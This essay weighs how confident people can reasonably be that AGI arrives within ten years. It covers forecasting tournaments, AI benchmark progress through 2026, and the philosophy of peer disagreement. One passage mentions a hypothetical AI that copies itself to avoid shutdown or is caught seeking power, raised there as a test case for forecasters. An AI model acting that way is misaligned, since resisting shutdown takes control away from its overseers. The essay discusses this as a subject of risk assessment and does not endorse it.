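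Alexander replied that Kelvin may also have learned from earlier scientists' mistakes. Today's physicists should be compared with past physicists who had studied their predecessors' errors, some of whom made new ones. Alexander suggested checking whether the best physicists of 1950 predicted the next fifty years better than those of 1850 did. If they did not, knowing about old mistakes does little to prevent new ones.

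komponisto is right that doubt needs reasons, but with AGI there are plenty. A person who studies a murder case can see most of the evidence that will ever exist about an event that has already happened. A ten-year forecast of AGI depends partly on discoveries that nobody has made yet. The skeptic in this case has no file to read that would make 0.1 percent as well supported as komponisto thought it was for Knox.

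### What ignorance can justify

Some people argue that since nobody can predict AI, everyone should give AGI a substantial chance, such as 10 percent within ten years. Baumann objected in a 2018 post that the same reasoning would give 10 percent to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and a complete breakdown of the global financial system. If enough poorly understood events each get 10 percent, some upheaval within the decade becomes almost certain. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one is 34 percent with four events (1 − 0.9^4) and 90 percent with 22.

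Upheavals on this scale have been much less frequent than that. Suppose history suggests a 20 percent chance of at least one in a decade. If 22 kinds of upheaval are equally likely, each should get a probability of about 1 percent (1 − 0.99^22 ≈ 0.20). Baumann concluded that someone who knows nothing should give each event a probability much lower than 10 percent.

This argument limits the sum of the probabilities, but they don't all have to be equal. One event at 10 percent and 21 others at 0.5 percent produce nearly the same total as 22 events at 1 percent. A commenter thought AGI deserved different treatment because people have much more data on nuclear war and financial crises. AI researchers' forecasts also changed with the wording of the question, which the commenter took as a sign of unusual uncertainty. The money and effort going into AGI are further reasons to rank it above most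 other events on the list.

Baumann thought people were not entirely ignorant about AGI, because they could look at the rate of progress. By late 2018, he had seen nothing comparable to the success of the Go program AlphaGo since March 2016, though the first GPT paper had come out earlier in 2018. His forecast of at most 1 to 2 percent by late 2028 could still turn out well, but he had missed the most important development of the period, which is the kind of mistake that e represents. An estimate of 1 or 2 percent leaves some room for such a mistake, while 0.1 percent leaves very little.

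### When 50 percent reflects knowledge

On questions with two possible answers, a person can be right half the time by tossing a coin, so good calibration at 50 percent doesn't prove that they know anything.

The forecaster's predictions about other technologies with a 50 percent chance of arriving within ten years are more informative. If five such independent predictions all failed, the forecaster would have been either unlucky or too optimistic, because the chance of five failures is only about 3 percent if each estimate was right. A habit of saying 50 percent too often is therefore much easier to detect than an error rate slightly above 0.1 percent.

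Some forecasts of 50 percent come from the principle of indifference, which says that a person with no reason to favor any of several possibilities should give them all the same probability. AGI either arrives within ten years or it doesn't, so each outcome gets 50 percent. By the same reasoning, as Alexander notes, someone could claim a 50 percent chance that Hell exists. The trouble is that people can divide up the possibilities in many ways:

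| Possibilities that get equal probability | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|
| Within ten years, or not | 50% |
| Within ten years, later this century, or after that (including never) | 33% |
| Each of the next nine decades, or after that (including never) | 10% |
| Each of the next 1,000 years | 1% |
| Each of the next 10,000 years | 0.1% |

Someone who knows nothing about when AGI will arrive can thus reach either 50 percent or 0.1 percent. The two-way split also gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by any deadline, whether 2036 or 2056, which would leave no chance of it arriving between those years.

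Byrnes acknowledged that his even odds on a new approach were rough. He wrote that some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more, "who knows, shrug". This reasoning is better than splitting the probability between two labels, because it draws on how long other developments in AI took. But further evidence could easily change the estimate.

A 50 percent forecast is more informative if it comes from evidence that could have led to a different number. The 49 percent forecast, for example, multiplies a 70 percent chance that the trend in software tasks continues by a 70 percent chance that the trend leads to AGI if it does. If progress on those tasks slowed, the first probability would fall, and the forecast with it. Someone who says 50 percent only because there are two possible outcomes would have no reason to change that number.

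Forecasts with the same probability can also rest on very different amounts of evidence. A person could give a 50 percent chance of heads both to a coin that has landed heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses and to a bent coin that nobody has tossed. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the estimate for the first barely changes. The estimate for the bent coin rises to 11/12, or about 92 percent, under Laplace's rule, which assumes that every possible bias was equally likely at the start.

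An AGI forecast can similarly be an average of two world-models. Suppose a person thinks there is an even chance that current methods are enough to reach AGI. If they are enough, the person gives AGI a 95 percent chance within ten years, and if they are not, a 5 percent chance. The overall forecast is then 50 percent. Evidence that is nine times more probable if current methods are enough than if they are not would raise it to 86 percent. A forecast of 50 percent can therefore be reasonable and still change a lot within a year.

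### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some philosophers think that when evidence is this weak, no single probability is right. A person can instead have an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities, such as everything from 1 to 40 percent. They update on evidence by applying Bayes' rule to every probability in the set. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 4 turns a range of 1 to 40 percent into one of about 4 to 73 percent, but the odds at the top are still 66 times the odds at the bottom. If the range starts out as 0 to 100 percent, evidence of this kind can never narrow it, because Bayes' rule leaves probabilities of 0 and 100 percent unchanged.

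Ranges also make it harder to decide what to do. If a precaution is worth taking only when the chance of AGI is above 5 percent, a range of 1 to 40 percent doesn't settle the matter. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the engineers' warnings before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, argues that people who manage risks often have only imprecise and disputed probabilities, but have to use them anyway because doing nothing is also a choice. Alexander makes a similar point about Knightian uncertainty, which supposedly can't be expressed as a probability. A bank that loses money because of it is no better off than a bank that loses the same amount on an ordinary gamble.

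An imprecise credence can still rule out some forecasts. A person whose range runs from 1 to 40 percent can reject 0.1 percent as too low and 50 percent as too high without choosing a single number.

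## What events before AGI can reveal

AGI may be decades away, so comparing two world-models before then requires looking at what each implied about earlier events. An event can help distinguish between them if they implied different probabilities for it beforehand and accuracy about it has some bearing on accuracy about AGI.

Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 0.2 percent chance that the faster world-model is correct, and that under it AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within ten years. The skeptic's overall estimate is then 0.1 percent (0.002 × 0.5). If something happens that was ten times more probable under the faster model than under the skeptic's own, the skeptic's credence in the faster model should rise to about 2 percent, and the estimate for AGI to about 1 percent. Three independent surprises of that strength would raise the AGI estimate to about 33 percent.

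### The 2022 tournament's short-range forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks asked for many forecasts of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* puts the number of participants at 169, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve:

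| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

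Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The last column is the likelihood ratio in favor of the experts. After the Olympiad result alone, someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI should be about 79 percent confident that the experts understood it better.

The four results aren't independent, because all four depended on how quickly language models improved in general. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, or six bits. At the other extreme, suppose AI could win Olympiad gold only in a future where it also reached the other three scores. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the gold medal, and the combined ratio would be 3.7, or about two bits. The right figure is probably between two and six bits.

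Even six bits of evidence in favor of the experts would not count as six bits in favor of a 50 percent chance of AGI within a decade, because the experts also thought each of these results unlikely and, in the same tournament, gave AGI less than a 50 percent chance by 2050. The results show that forecasters who expected faster progress on these tests were more accurate, but the two sides disagree partly about whether such progress brings AGI closer.

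The forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. Part of the AI experts' success may therefore come from specialists' general optimism about their own subject, which happened to be right for AI because the field moved quickly.

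The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. These results give some support to extrapolating trends over two or three years, but much less to extrapolating them until AI can do everything.

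The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero. Each side's overall record so far therefore gives little reason to prefer its long-range view. But few of the 38 short-run questions were about AI, and the long-range questions were about catastrophes, so the result might be different for AI forecasts and AGI dates alone.

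A more relevant test comes in 2030, when we can check whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. (Hadshar reports 3 percent for the tournament's experts, but that figure may include specialists in other fields.) If Bostrom has affirmed it, the result would favor the experts by 9 to 1. If he has not, it would favor the superforecasters by only 0.99 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.1 to 1.

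### Why good cruxes are scarce

After the tournament, the organizers looked for more informative questions. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilization) by 2100. The skeptical group was nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group was 11 domain experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks, participants read background material, discussed it online and on video calls, and searched for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*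 in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, but many participants said the project's arguments were not the reason. In odds, the final estimates still differ by a factor of about 200. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the difference. Resolving one of the best near-term cruxes the groups found would, on average, close about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair of participants.

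To rank possible cruxes, the institute used the value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to a question to improve their forecast. Suppose Ana gives AGI a 20 percent chance within ten years. She also thinks there is a 25 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI will carry out a month-long research project as well as a good scientist. If that happens, she will raise her estimate for AGI to 50 percent, and if not, she will lower it to 10 percent. These numbers are consistent because the weighted average of the two possible estimates equals her current one (0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20). If the average were higher, she should already have raised today's estimate.

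The Brier score gives one way to measure what the answer is worth to her. A person who believes their own forecast of p expects a Brier score of p × (1 − p):

Expected score today: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

Expected score once she has the answer: 0.25 × (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.75 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.13

The value of the information is the difference, 0.03. An oracle that told Ana whether AGI would arrive in time would improve her expected score by 0.16, to zero. The answer to the research question is therefore worth about 19 percent as much as the oracle's.

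A question about an earlier event has no value to a forecaster if the answer would not change her forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the code behind the study, includes the example of Eve, who gives an AI catastrophe a 3 percent chance. She would still say 3 percent after a cyberattack that killed or injured at least a hundred people, so learning whether one will happen has zero value for her, however important the attack itself might be. By the institute's measure, at least half of the participants in each group had some question worth at least 5 to 10 percent as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

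The answer to a question can be valuable to one person without reducing their disagreement with someone else. Ben gives AGI a 0.1 percent chance. He thinks there is a 5 percent chance that an AI will complete the research project, which would raise his estimate for AGI to 1 percent. If none does, he would lower it to about 0.05 percent. The gap between his estimate and Ana's is now 19.9 percentage points. It would grow to 49 points if an AI succeeded and shrink to about 10 if none did. Ben is nearly sure that none will, so he expects the gap to average about 12 points afterward, with almost all of the change coming from Ana's estimate. Ana expects it to average nearly 20 points, about the same as now.

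If Ana and Ben gave the AI the same chance of success, neither would expect the gap between their estimates, in percentage points, to shrink on average. A good crux therefore has to be something they already disagree about, as well as something that matters to both. The institute doubts that any single question would bring people who are very far apart much closer together, because if such a question existed, they would already disagree less.

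The questions most informative to the concerned group were mostly about research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, while those most informative to the skeptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments for danger but would take such a demonstration seriously. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years went by without one.

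This dispute was about catastrophe, though, and the participants hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. They differed about the consequences. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

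Progress in AI capabilities may have turned out to be a weak crux because people who already expect capable AI this century, and expect to survive it, have no reason to be alarmed when it improves. But an early success could directly contradict the view that AGI has almost no chance of arriving within ten years.

A small pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found a question that works this way. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Progress would count as having tripled in speed if effective compute grew as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent.

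The participants then supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The estimates became 20.5 and 18 percent, and almost all of the change came from the superforecasters. A high score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, would have been much less informative, because many of them already expected AI to achieve one by 2027. The survey was tiny, and even when the groups agreed that progress would be faster, they still disagreed widely about its effects on society. But it suggests that AI's performance on long, open-ended research would be useful evidence about AGI timing.

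### The skeptic's reasons, fourteen months later

Most of the reasons in Bouchard's October 2025 post were claims about what AI could not yet do. In the comments, Bouchard agreed that significant improvement in those areas would be a reason to think AGI is closer. By December 2026, there was enough evidence to check four of those claims.

**New discoveries.** Bouchard wrote that language models had not produced a useful new idea in any field. In mathematics, Bouchard would count a model that could read the literature and come up with new proofs when told to, but not one that only helped mathematicians search for existing results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, mentions that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s.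 The conjecture holds that any network that stays connected when any one link is cut has a collection of loops that together pass along every link exactly twice.

People had posed the problem, so the proof doesn't show that an AI can decide which questions are worth asking. But the claim that language models have discovered nothing is no longer true.

**ARC-AGI-2** is a benchmark of visual puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. People find them fairly easy. Bouchard had put the benchmark and its predecessor at the top of an earlier list of reasons, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (Yarrow, 2025), and pointed out in October that the best AI systems scored below 30 percent.

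In the competition that ARC Prize (2025) reported on in December 2025, the winning entry scored 24 percent. A year later the best entry scored 91.25 percent, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize. Commercial models scored even higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, at 95.8 percent.

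Scores on the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, also rose sharply within months. The test puts an AI into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. The record was 7.8 percent until Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could keep only its own notes, and 99.9 percent when the testing software also preserved its earlier reasoning.

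ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares how much experience the model and people needed. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and on 96 percent of the levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who finished. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating people from AI. The result is directly relevant to Bouchard's definition of AGI, which requires a system to learn from as little experience as a person does.

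It covers only one narrow kind of learning. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, which real work often lacks, and ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be AGI. A skeptic can add that passing ARC-AGI-2 proves little because it was meant to be a low bar. But if failing the test was evidence against AGI arriving soon, passing it must be evidence in favor, even if it is weaker evidence than a failure would have been. Suppose a skeptic had thought that AI would pass by the end of 2026 with a probability of 90 percent if AGI was less than ten years away, and 30 percent if it was not. A failure would have divided the skeptic's odds of AGI within ten years by seven (0.7 ÷ 0.1), while a pass multiplies them by three (0.9 ÷ 0.3).

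**Agents.** Bouchard thought AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, were very poor and did not expect them to improve rapidly, because there is no store of training examples comparable to the text on the internet. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026.

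Agents have also improved at AI research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautions that some of the gain may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) repeats this caution.

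The expectation of slow improvement has therefore held up poorly, but the description of agents as unreliable has held up better. In July, the best agent still failed at about five out of six freelance projects.

Bouchard thought work of real economic value was the best test of AI, and found little sign that companies outside the AI industry were benefiting. OpenAI's figures show heavy use within the industry. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents would have cost a customer $2,400 a day, 62 percent more than in September. In an internal poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024.

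These researchers work for the company that makes the tools and don't pay for them, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how useful the tools would be in an insurance office or a hospital. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are a fairer sample of ordinary paid work, and AI's success rate on them has grown quickly from a very low base. These results are also consistent with Naam's complaint that AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks. The evidence has weakened this reason less than the other three.

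### Remaining grounds for doubt

The skeptics' strongest evidence concerns research in which nobody has specified the steps. In tests published in May 2026, AI agents tried to improve one part of a machine-learning system at a time. They could study strong human-designed methods and had several attempts at each task, but they were still far from reliably matching those methods. They were better at tuning existing methods than at inventing new ones that held up in controlled tests.

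*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar result that a group based at Princeton obtained with whole research papers. The group found two teams with unpublished AI papers and gave AI agents the research questions, six days, and thousands of dollars to spend. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When an automated review pointed out a weakness, they added a caveat and carried on. Both stopped with hours left, having spent less than half of the budget for running the models. Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach. Still,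 these failures resemble the trouble with unfamiliar problems that Bouchard described.

People also still supply most of the new ideas at OpenAI. Researchers on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to people, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One said their idea started working only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring continued to credit people with every idea they named.

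Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) similarly describes agents that can do well-defined research tasks lasting several days but can seldom do high-level planning. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a complex board game to test whether AI improves with practice, and reported that models struggled to learn from experience. That finding may already be out of date, because Astra succeeded at ARC-AGI-3 two months later.

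TasteVal, a recent test described in Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), points the other way. In the test, a model chooses experiments to solve a problem in AI development, and a separate coding agent runs them. Across eight problems, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best attempts of 24 specialists while using less than half as much computing power for experiments. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results showed no such acceleration.

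TasteVal gave the models predefined problems with quick, checkable results. The Princeton group's agents had to keep choosing what to do next for six days. If both findings are right, AI has become good at picking the next experiment but remains poor at running a long investigation. Even so, Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, expects faster progress than he did in May, when he gave a 30 percent chance that an AI would be able to train its own successor by 2027. By October, after TasteVal and advances in mathematics, he considered 2027 the most likely date.

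### How far the estimates should move

The size of the update depends on how surprising the year was under each world-model. The probabilities below are illustrative judgments of what two forecasters might have said in October 2025. "Advances" means the proofs, the puzzle scores and the improvement in agents, and "shortfalls" means the failures at open-ended research.

| | Forecaster at 0.1% | Forecaster at 50% |
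|---|---|---|
| Chance of the advances if AGI arrives within ten years | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of the advances if it does not | 8% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of the advances | 10 | 2 |
| Chance of the shortfalls if AGI arrives within ten years | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of the shortfalls if it does not | 95% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio of the shortfalls | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| New estimate | 0.7% | 60% |

The forecaster at 0.1 percent gave the advances a low probability because they expected language models to stall, as Bouchard did. The forecaster at 50 percent expected fast progress for a few years even if it later ran into a limit, so they learn less from the same advances. Neither learns much from the shortfalls, because even if AGI were to arrive in 2034, most people would have predicted that AI still couldn't run an open-ended research project in 2026.

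On these numbers, the skeptic's estimate rises sevenfold and the gap narrows from ten bits to about 7.6. The size of this update depends heavily on the 8 percent chance the skeptic gave the advances without AGI. If that chance had been 27 percent, the ratio would be 3 and the new estimate about 0.2 percent. At 2.7 percent, the ratio would be 30 and the estimate a little over 2 percent. An estimate between 0.2 and 2 percent seems reasonable for someone who started at 0.1 percent for the reasons in Bouchard's post. Raising it to 20 percent would take much stronger evidence than the year provided.

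A skeptic could keep the estimate at 0.1 percent by arguing that the advances were just as likely whether or not AGI is near. But then their absence in 2025 was not evidence against AGI being near, and the low estimate needs other support. Bouchard's case has some, because Bouchard also thought that a new approach to AI would take more than seven years to develop. The year's events bear on that timeline mainly through the help that AI can give researchers.

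The two-route formula gives a similar answer. For the forecaster at 0.1 percent, the chance that current methods can lead to AGI (q) was 0.5 percent. Raising q tenfold, to 5 percent, and keeping everything else the same brings the total chance of AGI within a decade to about 0.5 percent.

People near 50 percent should check their own record in the same way. Bouchard pointed out in the post that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, which did not happen across the industry in that time. Someone who expected AI to be running open-ended research by the middle of 2026 should treat the Princeton group's result as evidence against their world-model, and might lower their estimate to slightly below 50 percent by the end of the year.

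Both forecasters can make the next test more informative by writing down their probabilities in advance. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If one person gives that a 40 percent chance and the other 1 percent, success would favor the first forecast by 40 to 1, and failure would favor the second by about 1.7 to 1. They would also need to agree on a judge, since OpenAI has an interest in declaring that it met its own goal. Repeating the Princeton group's experiment with month-long projects, and with reviewers who don't know which papers an AI wrote, would test for something close to the result that made the forecasts of METR's experts and superforecasters converge.

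## What informed people should do when they disagree this much

Most of the events that could favor one forecast over the other are years away. Until then, informed people who put the chance of AGI within ten years at 0.1 percent and those who put it at 50 percent are aware of each other's estimates. Each side has to decide whether the other's opinion is a reason to change its own.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

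Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal. Under these conditions, one person could not estimate 50 percent while the other estimates 0.1 percent. A prior probability is the one someone assigns before seeing the evidence. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

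The theorem works because opinions carry information. Econlib (2015) quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows. Suppose two ideal reasoners both start by giving AGI a 10 percent chance within ten years, or odds of 1 to 9, and then study separate, independent evidence. One ends at 50 percent, so the other can work out that this person's evidence had a likelihood ratio of 9. The other ends at 0.1 percent, which implies a ratio of 1/111. Once they have exchanged numbers, both should combine the evidence:

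1/9 × 9 × 1/111 = 1/111, or about 0.9 percent

The answer depends heavily on the probability they started from. If both had begun at 1 percent, the same two estimates would imply stronger evidence for AGI and weaker evidence against it, and both people would end at about 9 percent. If both had begun at 50 percent, the person now at 50 percent would have learned nothing, and both would end at 0.1 percent.

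The two sides in this dispute have no common prior. A skeptic may start near 0.1 percent, while someone else starts near even odds. Their numbers aren't common knowledge either. Hassabis has probably never seen Bouchard's forum post, and listeners can only guess how closely Hassabis's public statements match his beliefs. The theorem also assumes that both people apply Bayes' rule perfectly, which nobody does.

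Hassabis has seen unreleased systems that outsiders have not, so his opinion may reflect evidence they lack. But much of the evidence in this dispute is public, and the two sides disagree mainly about what it means. Each side therefore learns less from the other's estimate than it would if they had separate evidence.

### Near-certainty on opposite sides

On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander proposed the more modest rule that two rational people shouldn't both end up 99.9 percent sure of opposite answers. He imagined two equally clear-thinking friends who compare their evidence but don't change each other's minds, with no body of experts on either side. Each should worry about having missed something, because someone who reasons about as well as they do reached such a different conclusion.

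People often break this rule. In a survey of 1,400 LessWrong readers, about 80 were at least 99.9 percent sure that our galaxy contains other intelligent life, and about 170 were equally sure that it doesn't. So at least 80 people were wrong about something they considered almost certain.

Alexander's rule doesn't cover the AGI dispute, because only the skeptic is nearly certain. A person at 50 percent thinks AGI is as likely as not to miss the deadline. The skeptic's opposite would be someone 99.9 percent sure that AGI will arrive within the decade, and the two would be about twenty bits apart.

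But the skeptic should worry about having missed something. The formula for model error applies, with the other forecaster's number as the fallback. If each forecaster sees a 5 percent chance that the other is right, the skeptic's estimate rises from 0.1 to about 2.6 percent, while the other's falls only from 50 to 47.5 percent. To stay near 0.1 percent, the skeptic has to be almost certain that the other forecaster is wrong. That certainty might be reasonable if the other forecaster says "50 percent" only to mean "I don't know", but it is much harder to defend if they have thought about the subject for years.

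### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between "epistemic peers", people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* describes two people with equally good eyesight who watch the close finish of a horse race and disagree about which horse won. Many people find it obvious that both should now be unsure.

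The equal weight view applies this to every disagreement between peers. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, describes it as moving halfway to the peer's credence. Kelly says that Adam Elga explicitly accepts the view and that David Christensen is sympathetic to it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, starts from the fact that people have limited evidence and don't always respond to it well, so being rational partly means allowing for one's own mistakes. He thinks disagreement from other competent people often requires a person to be much less confident.

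Supporters of equal weight also argue that the alternative has an absurd result. Suppose two friends each judge who won a long series of races. If one of them could reasonably be 70 percent confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after 100 disagreements that friend could conclude, without checking any results, that they had been right about 70 times and were the better judge.

If the two AGI forecasters are peers, averaging their probabilities with equal weight would put both at about 25 percent. The skeptic's revision would be much larger in terms of odds, which would rise by a factor of 334 (8.4 bits), while the other forecaster's odds would fall by a factor of three (1.6 bits).

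Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two people's evidence supports giving a hypothesis a 20 percent chance, but one gives it 80 percent and the other 20. Under equal weight, both have to move 30 points, although only one of them made a mistake. If the evidence supports 30 percent and two peers say 70 and 90, equal weight makes 80 percent the reasonable answer for both, even though both overestimated.

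But Kelly doesn't think people can ignore their peers. In an earlier paper, he doubted that a peer's opinion adds anything once both people have the same evidence, but he changed his mind. He now imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to colleagues, who each reject it independently. The mathematician should become less confident even though the proof is sound, because people can't always tell when they have reasoned well. On Kelly's revised view, people should weigh the original evidence and other people's opinions according to how strong each is.

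The evidence about AGI falls far short of proof. Bouchard, for example, called it an intuition that a new approach would almost certainly take more than seven years. Even on Kelly's view, people who have little evidence for a belief should be fairly willing to revise it when other informed people disagree. The same applies to someone who offers 50 percent as a casual guess. Kelly's argument supports people who can show where the other side has misread the evidence, but not people who only have a strong hunch.

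Kelly also suspects that the same evidence can support a range of credences, so two people who differ slightly can both be reasonable and neither has to change their estimate. His example is someone who is 70 percent confident and meets someone slightly less confident. The range would have to be extraordinarily wide to include both 50 percent and 0.1 percent.

### Who counts as an equal

The equal weight view applies only to people who consider each other equals. To judge this fairly, a person can set aside their own reasoning about AGI and ask who would be more likely to be right if the two disagreed. Friends who disagree about arithmetic can look at how often each has been right before, but with AGI, most of the related questions are also in dispute. A skeptic may think a colleague is wrong about how language models learn, what benchmarks measure and how useful AI is at work, and so may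 trust that colleague less about AGI too.

This can be reasonable, but all three opinions may come from one world-model. Anyone who judges people this way can dismiss nearly everyone who disagrees. It is safer to look for signs of good judgment that both sides would accept:

| Group | Reasons to trust them about AGI | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and company heads | They know the methods well, and some have seen unreleased systems | People who expect AGI soon are likelier to enter the field, and some benefit from optimism |
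| Superforecasters | They have proven records on short-range questions | Those records say little about new technologies over ten years, and many know less about AI |
| Forum writers | They often publish their reasoning and answer objections in detail | Most have no forecasting record, and they choose to write because they have strong views |

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests in an interview that superforecasters deserve more trust if the world is changing in familiar ways, and specialists deserve more if AI is changing so fast that only people close to the research can follow it (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). But the two sides also disagree about how fast AI is changing. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

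The opinions of a field's members can also mislead because people's views affect whether they join. Suppose 1,000 students have read the same evidence, and 100 of them expect AGI within ten years. If 30 percent of those 100 become AI researchers and only 2 percent of the other 900 do, the field gains 30 people who expect AGI within ten years and 18 who don't. More than 60 percent of the new researchers expect it, compared with 10 percent of the students, although nobody has learned anything new. What researchers learn on the job is evidence, so it would help to know how many changed their minds after joining the field, and in which direction.

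Self-selection may also have skewed the tournament's two groups. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong, and he suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy to take part. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* point out that 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Karger also warns that the truth doesn't have to lie between the two groups' estimates, because both could be wrong in the same direction.

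Some skeptics reject deferring to others on this subject. In the comments on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, one argued that people should evaluate arguments, not the people who make them. Another commenter replied that anyone can misjudge an argument, so it makes sense to move at least partway toward the views of credible people who disagree. A third thought outsiders should defer to climate scientists but not to people who expect AGI soon, since many intelligent people have also spent years studying UFOs.

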